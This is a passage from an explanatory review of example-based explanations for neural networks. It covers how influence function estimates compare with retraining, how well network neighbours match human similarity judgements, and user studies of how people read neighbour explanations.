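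A better experiment would retrain several networks with the neighbours and several without, then compare the averages. As a control, it would also remove the same number of random images from the same class. A negative result would still count only against the claim that the neighbours influenced the prediction, because a neighbour search finds only similar examples.

### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

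An influence function, by contrast, is meant to predict the effect of removing a training example, so retraining without that example tests it directly. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran this test on networks of increasing size. They began with a tiny network trained on the Iris flower dataset, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

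For larger networks, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a query and retrained the network without each one in turn. Each retraining started from the trained weights and ran for 6% of the original training steps. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. One query was the test image with the highest loss, and the other had a typical loss.

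| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, typical loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the small network, which Koh and Liang had used in their successful test, but poor for ResNet50. They were usually worse for the query with a typical loss, which matters because people will want explanations of ordinary predictions too. Each column comes from a single query, and in the small network the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. Basu and colleagues suggest several causes, including the steeper curvature of the loss in deep networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting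 the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the reason unclear.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both of the queries that Basu and colleagues tried. They also ran a control of the kind that Yadav and Chaudhuri lacked, training the original network for two more passes without removing any images. The loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes like these can hide the effect of removing a single image, so the retraining results were unreliable and the low correlations don't show that the influence estimates were wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

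### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are mostly accurate answers to a question other than "what would happen if we retrained without this example?" They divide the mismatch into five parts:

1. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution from continuing with the trained weights, which is what the influence formula assumes.
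2. Damping, the constant added to make the Hessian invertible, has the effect of keeping the new weights close to the old ones.
3. Training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Retraining then also shows the effect of extra training, as in the ImageNet control.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The software computes the inverse Hessian only approximately.

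Only the last two sources of mismatch are errors in the usual sense. The first three arise because retraining and the formula measure different things, and they accounted for most of the mismatch in experiments with several kinds of network.

Bae and colleagues then define the other question exactly. Let θ₀ be the trained parameters and x the training example of interest. They look for the parameters θ that minimise

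(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) − (1/n) ℓ(x, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The term Dᵢ, called a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's output for training example i has moved from its original output. With the cross-entropy loss, including this term amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on x, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), describes how the network would change if it had to do slightly worse on x while keeping its other predictions and its parameters nearly the same.

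The next table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three measures of the effect of removing an example, for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
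| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF far better than they match either kind of retraining. The individual figures are rough, since Bae and colleagues repeated the training with only 20 different examples removed. Basu and colleagues found that both kinds of retraining gave similar correlations and that depth made the estimates worse, whereas Bae and colleagues found large differences between the two kinds of retraining and no strong relationship with depth.

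The reply is partly circular, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the assumptions behind the influence formula. The two should therefore agree unless the straight-line approximation or the software is poor. Their results are useful because they show that these two sources of error are usually small, but they don't show that the PBRF is what a person wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it may be more useful than retraining when training stopped early, because it leaves out the effect of extra training.

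Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats its estimates as approximations of the PBRF, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the modified formula as exact for the PBRF. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original form's unrealistic assumptions.

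A high influence score justifies the claim that making the network slightly worse at the example photograph, while changing as little else as possible, would also lower its confidence in its prediction for the query. It doesn't justify the stronger caption "without this photograph, the network would have been less sure that your bird is a tree sparrow". The estimates get worse when several examples are removed together, because the error from the straight-line approximation rises sharply. Adding up the scores of ten photographs shown in an explanation therefore doesn't reliably estimate the effect of removing them all.

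### Rebuilding the query's gradient

How much do the selected examples explain together? Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to measure this without retraining. SimplEx rebuilt a query's activation vector from a few examples, and their score does something similar with the loss gradient:

1. Compute the gradient g(q) of the query, using the model's own output as the label, and the gradients of the k selected examples.
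2. Find weights tⱼ for the examples so that the mixture ĝ = Σⱼ tⱼ g(xⱼ) comes close to g(q). No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1.
3. Divide the squared length of g(q) by the squared length of the error, g(q) − ĝ, with both averaged over the queries. Express the ratio in decibels, which are ten times its base-10 logarithm.

At 0 dB, the error is as large as the gradient, as it would be if the predicted gradient were zero. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and at −10 dB it is ten times the squared length. The weights can't be negative, so irrelevant examples can't cancel each other out. The weights also sum to 1, so a user can read them as the relative importance of the examples.

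Schoenegger and Roth tested three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 86,600 training texts with two gradient-based methods and with BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query. The table gives the scores, in decibels, for ten selected texts.

| Selection | Two gradient-based methods | BM25 |
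|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Top 100, balancing rank and coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 | **30.0** |
| Top 100, coverage only | −19.5 and −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Ten random texts | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Bottom ten | **−0.1** | −1.0 |

For the gradient-based methods, the top ten texts did much worse than ten random ones. At −22.9 dB, the squared error is nearly 200 times the gradient's squared length. Schoenegger and Roth point to two known problems with the most influential texts, which are often outliers that rank highly for many queries and often repeat one another. The best selection contained the least influential texts. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that these suit explanations that support the model's prediction, because removing them would be least likely to change it.

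Part of the pattern may come from the way the score is calculated. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and the explanation contains one example, whose weight must then be 1. An example with gradient (5, 0) points in the same direction as the query's gradient, but the squared error is 16 and the score is −12 dB. An unrelated example with gradient (0, 0.1) scores −0.04 dB, because it adds almost nothing. If the weights could sum to less than 1, the best possible score would never fall below 0 dB, since every weight could be set to zero. So a very low score may mean only that the selected gradients are long, and a score just below zero may mean that they are short, which seems to be why the least influential texts score best.

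A long gradient in the right direction helps when the model takes a training step, which might explain why Li and colleagues found that training for one step on the top gradient matches made a model's response much more probable. In a similar check, however, Schoenegger and Roth trained each model for one step on the selected texts and compared the effect on its original output with that of training on random texts. Selections that scored below 0 dB helped no more than random ones on average, so the length of the gradients can't be the whole explanation.

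The correlation between the score and the benefit from training was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those above 0 dB. The score is therefore useful mainly for comparing good selections with each other. Schoenegger and Roth say that relevance in this sense is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one.

Their remedy for repetition is to choose a set that represents the whole group of highly ranked texts. It starts with the 100 top-ranked texts and builds the selection one text at a time. The coverage of a selection S is

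F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j in S} sim(i, j),

which finds, for each of the 100 texts, the similarity of the closest text in the selection, and adds up the results. A near-copy of a text already in S adds almost nothing to F. Each step adds the text with the best combination of extra coverage and high rank, and a parameter λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 only rank counts, and at λ = 1 only coverage counts. In one example, the ordinary top five contained several texts with very similar prompts, and with λ at 0.5 or 0.75 only one of them remained.

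The remedy raised the gradient-based scores by two to three decibels, which still left them far below random selection. It can't raise them further if all 100 candidates are unsuitable. It helped BM25 more, raising its score from 22.2 to 30.0 dB at λ = 0.5. At 30 dB, the squared error is a thousandth of the gradient's squared length. Such a close match is surprising for ten texts and may mean that the training data contain near-copies of some queries, which a search for shared words would easily find.

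### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Influence functions pass the randomisation test and match the PBRF, but they usually fail the class test and do badly at predicting retraining. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a general account of such conflicts. They studied explanations that score or select features of the input, and rewrote eight published criteria in a common form with three parts:

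- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model;
- the assessment, which determines what response to an alteration counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number.

Two criteria that differ in any of these parts can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For instance, sufficiency measures whether the selected features are enough to preserve the prediction when everything else is hidden, while comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when only the selected features are hidden. Suppose the bird network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for tree sparrow, and two explanations select one feature each.

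| Selected feature | Probability with only this feature visible | Probability with only this feature hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chestnut crown | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Cheek spot | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The crown scores higher on sufficiency because it preserves most of the probability on its own. Hiding the cheek spot lowers the probability more than hiding the crown does, so the cheek spot scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct, but they test different claims. "The network looked at the crown" could mean that the crown was enough for the prediction or that it was necessary.

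Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful, or accurate about the model, has no definite meaning until someone decides what the explanation claims. They argue that the explanation's intended use should determine this. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by dividing the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved applicant among the factors that caused it.

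In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. This divides the score accurately but leaves out the most useful corrections, because correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

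Their analysis covers feature explanations of a fixed model, so it excludes tests that involve retraining, and they don't apply it to examples. The argument seems to carry over, though, because a photograph beside a prediction isn't a definite claim until someone captions it. A developer can test the caption "The network represents these two birds similarly" by comparing activation vectors, but testing "The network would have been less sure without this photograph" requires repeated retraining, with a control. The same photograph can pass the first test and fail the second without contradiction, so the developer needs to write the caption before choosing the test.

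## Whether a network's neighbours are similar in human eyes

A network can represent two photographs of birds similarly even when they look nothing alike to a person. The value of an explanation by neighbours therefore depends partly on how closely similarity in the network matches similarity as people see it.

### What people mean by similar

Psychologists have often modelled similarity as closeness between points in a mental space, much as a k-NN search does with activation vectors. Amos Tversky rejected this model in 1977 because human judgements of similarity are asymmetric and depend on context, according to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). For example, people readily say that a portrait resembles its sitter, but rarely that the sitter resembles the portrait. A distance can't reproduce this asymmetry, because d(q, x)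 always equals d(x, q). The distance between two photographs also stays the same when other photographs appear beside them, although a person's judgement of their similarity may change.

Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. For Euclidean distance, the version for context c is

d_c(q, x) = √( Σᵢ w_{c,i} (qᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

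Suppose a space has one dimension for animals and one for vehicles. A dog is at (1, 0), a canoe at (0, 1) and a horse pulling a cart at (1, 1). If both weights are 1, the horse and cart is a distance of 1 from both the dog and the canoe. If the viewer has been looking at animals and the weight on the animal dimension rises to 4, the distance to the canoe doubles to 2, while the distance to the dog stays at 1. If the vehicle dimension gets the weight of 4 instead, the distance to the dog doubles and the distance to the canoe stays at 1.

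This answers the objection about context but not the one about asymmetry, since the formula still gives the same distance in both directions. An ordinary neighbour search answers neither objection, because it uses the same weights for every query and every viewer.

### The triplet task

Ratings of similarity on a scale from 1 to 10 are hard to compare, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. In the triplet task, a person sees three items and picks the odd one out, which also identifies the other two as the most similar pair. In another version, one item is the anchor, and the person picks which of the other two is more similar to it.

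Researchers can give a network the same test. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of each pair of activation vectors and treat the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets in which this matches a person's answer. Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a candelabra as (1, 3). The cosine is 0.99 for the cat and dog, 0.71 for the dog and candelabra, and 0.60 for the cat and candelabra. The candelabra is therefore the network's odd one out, and most people would choose it too. A triplet of a knife, a table and a candelabra has no obvious answer.

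Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. In an online experiment, 12,340 people gave about 4.7 million answers to triplets drawn at random from these objects, covering around 0.4% of the billion or so possible triplets. People often disagree, so no model can match every answer. The researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that a perfect model would match 67.2% of individual answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

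The table shows how some recent networks score. The CLIP figures come from *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), and the SigLIP figure from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). CLIP and SigLIP networks both learn to match images with text. The last column gives scores after the researchers adjusted the network's vectors to fit human judgements.

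| Network | Original vectors | Adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 59.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 46.7% | 60.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14, larger training set | 47.5% | 60.4% |
| SigLIP | – | **61.7%** |

The original ViT-L/14 gets about 40% of the way from guessing to the human ceiling, and the adjusted SigLIP about 85%.

Better classifiers aren't necessarily closer to human judgements. Across the networks in the 2022 study, accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation with the triplet score (0.099). Size and architecture also made little difference, but the training data and objective mattered much more. Early layers scored worse than late ones. In ordinary classifiers, the final class scores matched human judgements better than the last hidden layer, where neighbour searches usually take place.

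A person and a network can also agree, for different reasons, on which things are similar. If a representation places a dog closer to a cow than to a car, this could be because of animacy, naturalness, size or shape, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. A person may pick the car as the odd one out because it isn't an animal, while a network may separate it from the other two because it isn't standing on grass.

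### Animals against tools, or one dog against another

A random triplet usually contains three unrelated objects, so the THINGS score mostly reflects broad categories. If 100 of the 1,854 objects were animals, only about one triplet in 6,600 would contain only animals. The task also uses a single photograph of each object, so nobody compared two photographs of the same kind of thing.

The three photographs nearest to one of a tree sparrow, out of thousands, will mostly show small brown birds. An explanation by neighbours depends on whether a person would agree that these birds resemble the query more than other small brown birds do. Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test doesn't settle this, because it checks class labels instead of human judgements.

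The usual way of comparing a network with people can hide a failure at this level. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of objects, once for people and once for the network, and computes the correlation between the two lists. Suppose there are three animals and three tools, with these distances:

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 3 |
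| Dog and cat | 2 | 2 |
| Wolf and cat | 3 | 1 |
| Any animal and any tool | 10 | 10 |

If the distances among the tools are reversed in the same way, the correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.97, but none of the six objects has the same nearest neighbour for people as for the network. The correlation is high because of the large gap between animals and tools, which has no effect on the nearest neighbours because those depend on the small distances within each group.

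Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a stricter test. They estimated human distances between the THINGS objects from the triplet answers and took the network's distances from its last layer. A program then had to work out which object in the network corresponded to which object for people, using only the distances. In its simplest form, this means finding the pairing π that minimises

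Σᵢⱼ (D_{ij} − D′_{π(i)π(j)})²,

where D contains the human distances and D′ the network's. (The actual method also allows partial pairings.) If the program pairs the human dog with the network's dog, the match is correct at the fine level. If it pairs the dog with some other animal, the match is correct only at the coarse level. The table gives approximate results for 1,854 objects at the fine level and 20 categories at the coarse level.

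| Networks | RSA correlation | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CLIP networks | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| Best networks trained on labelled images | 0.4 | 10% | Over 40% |
| Contrastive networks trained on images alone | 0.4 | Chance | Chance (15%) |

Networks trained with and without labels correlate similarly with human similarity judgements, but only some of those trained with labels or text can match individual objects. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is important for fine agreement with people, though even the best CLIP networks matched only about one object in five.

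These figures are only a rough guide to whether people would find a network's neighbours similar. The program tries 500 starting points and keeps the solution with the smallest mismatch, and under this rule most of the other CLIP and labelled-image networks were also near chance. When the researchers instead kept the solution with the most correct matches, most of those networks reached about 10%, so the search may cause some of the failures. The pairing also depends on all the distances at once, so a network could agree with people about the neighbours of a dog and still fail because it arranges the furniture differently. Directly comparing each object's nearest neighbours for people and for the network would be more informative.

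In a 2024 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested fine distinctions with new human judgements from 473 people. Their dataset, Levels, has three kinds of triplet. The last column shows how often one person's answer matched the answer most of the others gave.

| Triplets | Original networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% |
| Objects within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% |
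| Triplets that test a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% |

The networks were good at detecting boundaries between categories, which is consistent with the category matches that Takahashi and colleagues found. They were much worse at judging which of several unrelated categories belong together. Comparisons within a category are the closest to an explanation by neighbours, and on these most networks scored between 46% and 58%. Only DINOv1, which learned from images without labels, came close to the human score. This result counts somewhat against the claim that fine agreement requires language, but the two tests differ too much for their results to contradict each other outright.

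### The effect of context

In a task much like viewing a network's neighbours, Born and colleagues showed people a query image surrounded by eight others and asked them to pick the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one rejected image. A model then had to identify the rejected image as the odd one out.

Their model adjusts similarity to the query, which serves as the context c:

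s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ.

Here x̃ᵢ is image i's vector after a learned adjustment and scaling to length 1. A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise some directions count for more than others, much as in Nosofsky's proposal.

One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model without context grouped the two vehicles and left out the dog. When the context was a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model left out the canoe. Across six networks, including three already adjusted to human judgements, using context improved accuracy by up to 15%.

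Part of that gain may arise simply because the model without context had no access to the query, although the query determined which images people chose. A rule that picks the two images closest to the query would be a tougher baseline. The formula is also still symmetric. Explanations by neighbours compare images with a reference image, and Born and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons may need an asymmetric formula.

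If context matters this much, each photograph in an explanation probably also affects how similar the others look to the query. A house sparrow beside three tree sparrows draws attention to the cheeks, whereas a heron in its place would draw attention to size. A search that scores every photograph separately can't account for this.

### Words in language models

For single words, language models come closer to human judgements than vision networks do for images. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models with up to 9 billion parameters on 2,539 triplets of words. For each triplet, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word, and the majority answer counted as correct. Guessing would score 50%, and the average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The models' activation vectors scored between 59%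 and 82%, with most above 75%. Size had no consistent effect, and a model with 450 million parameters reached 82%.

Further training to follow instructions (instruction tuning) often raised the score, for example from 66% to 79% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 59% to 78% for Minitron-4B. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, also found instruction tuning to be among the strongest predictors of agreement with people. They asked 77 models about triplets of THINGS objects and analysed the answers. Their result is only indirect evidence about neighbours, because a model's answers can differ from what its vectors imply. In Linhardt and colleagues' test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 80% when they compared its vectors and 48% when they asked it the question.

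The errors can be systematic. For the anchor "cat", most people considered "meow" closer than "rat", while every model without instruction tuning put "rat" closer. People apparently judged similarity by association and the models by category, both of which are reasonable. The models' distances also correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much people disagreed. So even when one neighbour is much closer than another, readers may not find it clearly more similar.

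The scores are slightly inflated, because Linhardt and colleagues used the same triplets to choose each model's best layer and to score it. The best layer also varied between model families. More importantly, the scores measure agreement about single words, whereas a search for training examples compares sentences or whole passages. Passages can be similar in subject, wording, tone or the kind of response they call for, so the agreement may not carry over.

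### Adjusting a network to human judgements

Researchers can also change the distances to suit people. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) proposed an early version, which keeps the network's activations and learns one weight per unit:

s(q, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ xᵢ.

The weights are those that best reproduce human ratings of similarity. Later methods learn a full matrix W, which can also mix units, and replace each vector h with Wh. To fit W to triplets, they turn the three similarities into probabilities. The probability that a and b are the most similar pair is

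p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

If the similarities are 0.99, 0.71 and 0.60, the most similar pair gets a probability of 0.41. Training changes W to raise the probability of the pairs that people chose.

Random triplets reward broad distinctions and give little reason to preserve fine ones. Suppose the first of two units separates animals from tools, and the second separates two breeds of dog. The query is a dog at (5, 1). Photographs A and B also show dogs, at (5.3, 1) and (5, 2), so A is nearer to the query, at a distance of 0.3 against 1. If W doubles the first unit and shrinks the second to a tenth, the distance to A becomes 0.6 and the distance to B becomes 0.1, so B is now the nearest neighbour. All three dogs are still far from every tool, so the triplet score hardly changes.

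In the 2023 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this damage on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a CLIP network. After a naive adjustment, which only limits the size of W, just 12.2% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. Their alternative, the gLocal transform, minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − mI‖².

L_global is the loss on the human triplets. L_local penalises changes in which photographs are close to each other, and α sets the balance between the two. The last term pulls W towards m times the identity matrix, where m is the average of W's diagonal entries. Such a matrix scales every direction equally and so leaves the neighbours unchanged.

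| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Photographs that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy after learning from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The naive and gLocal versions agree with people equally often on THINGS but have very different neighbours. A high triplet score therefore doesn't guarantee that an adjustment has preserved the network's neighbourhoods. Even the gLocal transform gives nearly a quarter of the photographs a new nearest neighbour, and in an explanation with three examples, any of the three could change.

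In the 2024 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the networks themselves. They first adjusted a SigLIP network to THINGS and used it as a teacher. They clustered the ImageNet photographs by the teacher's vectors, then built new triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities for these triplets, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

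On Levels, the retrained networks scored 65.7% to 68.6% for broadly different categories, up from 36.1% to 57.4%. This is higher than the 61.9% for people because the networks' similarities matched the majority answer more often than a typical individual did. The improvement was smaller within a category, where the networks scored 58.9% to 62.9%, still below the 65.9% for people. As expected, the method helps less with the fine distinctions that matter most for neighbours than with the broadest ones, because every new triplet contrasts one cluster with another.

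Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement has flaws that a network shouldn't necessarily copy, and that what counts as similar may vary between people and cultures. For example, a birdwatcher and a beginner would probably want different sparrows as neighbours.

### What adjusted neighbours describe

If a developer adjusts the distances used to find neighbours but keeps the original network for predictions, viewers will probably prefer the new neighbours, but these may no longer show which examples the network treats as similar. In one unadjusted network in the 2024 study, photographs of lizards lay close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. If this network labelled a lizard as a fruit, the photograph's original neighbours would give the viewer a clue to the mistake. After the adjustment, lizards lay close to other animals, so the viewer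 would see neighbours that didn't help explain the fruit label.

The adjustment need not remove any information. If W has an inverse, a developer can rewrite the output layer so that every prediction stays exactly the same:

w · h(x) = (W⁻ᵀ w) · (W h(x)).

Both sets of neighbours are then compatible with the network's predictions, but they differ in how well they reflect its decisions. In the example with the dogs, suppose the lead of one breed over the other equals the second activation. The lead is then 1 for both the query and photograph A, and 2 for photograph B. The original distance reflects the network's decisions better here because it ranks A first, while the adjusted distance ranks B first. A developer can detect such cases by comparing the network's scores for the neighbours found before and after the adjustment.

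Keeping the original distances also has a drawback, because people can't make sense of much of what they measure. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarities in each of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions. They then showed people the images that scored highest on some of these dimensions. People found no shared object, concept or visual appearance in 78% of the tested dimensions that were largely specific to one network, compared with 4% of those that recurred across many networks. Yet the specific dimensions contributed as much to a network's similarities as the shared ones. Some puzzling neighbours are therefore likely to be images that the network does represent as similar, although the study doesn't establish how much these dimensions affect predictions.

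Adjustment also makes different networks harder to tell apart. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision networks to THINGS and used each in turn to simulate human answers. They then fitted all 20 to those answers and checked whether the network that had produced them was the best at predicting new ones. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. The networks that the adjustment had changed most were among the hardest to identify. If an adjusted representation fits another network's answers almost as well as its own, its neighbours may reflect human similarity more than they reflect the network being explained.

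One solution is to use the retrained network for the predictions as well. Its neighbours then come from the representation that produces the predictions, and they should also make more sense to people. Retraining may also improve accuracy. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained classifiers on a single example per class, the retrained networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. But this approach replaces the original model, so it can't help explain a decision that the original has already made.

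A developer who must keep the original network could use the original distance to find the 50 photographs nearest the query, then show the three that are closest by the adjusted distance. All three would still come from the network's own neighbourhood. People might also make better decisions with neighbours chosen this way, though that wouldn't show that the neighbours describe the network. But if the network has grouped the 50 birds by the wooden feeder they sit on, the adjusted distance would rank the tree sparrows above the greenfinches, and the viewer would again conclude that the network had relied on plumage.

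## What people conclude from the neighbours they are shown

Seeing a query's neighbours could help a person notice that the network is wrong, but it could also make a wrong answer look reasonable. The effect depends largely on how much the person already knows and which neighbours they see.

### Wrong answers that seem less wrong

Ford and colleagues tested this with MNIST digits, which participants could read without help. In two online experiments, 349 people saw digits with the network's labels and rated how correct each label was, from 1 to 5. One group also saw three neighbours that a twin system had found by comparing contributions. The other group saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so the two screens looked much the same. The wrong labels were errors the network had actually made, such as a 6 labelled as a 0.

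In the first experiment, people gave wrong labels an average rating of 1.82 with the neighbours and 1.62 without them. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. The neighbours barely changed the ratings of correct labels. The same laboratory had found this pattern in an earlier experiment.

The effect is small, and people still recognised the errors as errors. Ford and colleagues think the neighbours let people see that the network was working consistently from confusing training data. Someone who suspects that the training labels were at fault might well judge the network's errors less harshly. If this explanation is right, the neighbours should also have changed how reasonable participants rated the wrong labels, but they had no clear effect on those ratings. The researchers suspect that participants understood "reasonable" in different ways. The instructions may also have made errors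 easier to forgive, whatever the neighbours looked like, because only the group shown neighbours was told that the network had been trained on digits labelled by people.

The number of errors significantly affected how much people trusted the system, but the neighbours did not. In the first experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the labels were wrong, depending on the group. Trust was much lower at 30% than at 3%, and fell little further at 60%. People who saw more errors also rated each error as more correct, with averages of 1.23, 1.93 and 1.99. This difference is several times as large as the effect of the neighbours. However, 3% of 30 digits is a single error, so the lowest average may depend on which digits the researchers picked.

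### An unfamiliar script

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, approximated the position of a beginner looking at sparrows, as opposed to an adult reading familiar digits, by adding a script that their participants couldn't read. They showed 96 English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland 21 MNIST digits and 21 digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. In each set, the network labelled 12 digits correctly and nine incorrectly, and participants saw three neighbours from a twin system with each label. Before each set, they saw an average image of every digit with its name.

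| | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for right labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of neighbours for wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |

Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it. The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings, because 96 people each rated 12 right labels in each script, for a total of 1,152 ratings per script, but the published totals are 1,144 and 1,097. If so, people who gave a wrong Kannada label a non-neutral rating accepted it 57% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

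People who don't know Kannada can see that a query differs a little from its neighbours, but not whether the difference makes it a different digit. With MNIST, readers know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 must close at the top. To people who lack such knowledge of Kannada digits, three neighbours that look roughly like the query seem to confirm the label.

Participants didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing. They rated the neighbours shown with wrong Kannada labels at least as helpful as those shown with wrong MNIST labels, and spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in either script. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether neighbours help people make better decisions.

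Every participant in Ford and Keane's experiment saw neighbours, so it can't establish their conclusion that neighbours didn't help people spot errors in the unfamiliar script. People might have done even worse without them. The experiment does show that seeing three neighbours doesn't make up for not knowing the subject.

### Predicting what the classifier will say

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether neighbours help people predict a classifier's answers, including the wrong ones. Their 149 participants worked with a classifier that decided whether a photograph was about baseball. Most of the photographs that weren't about baseball showed other sports. Participants went through three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned what the classifier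 had answered. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

| Average number of correct predictions out of 20 | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

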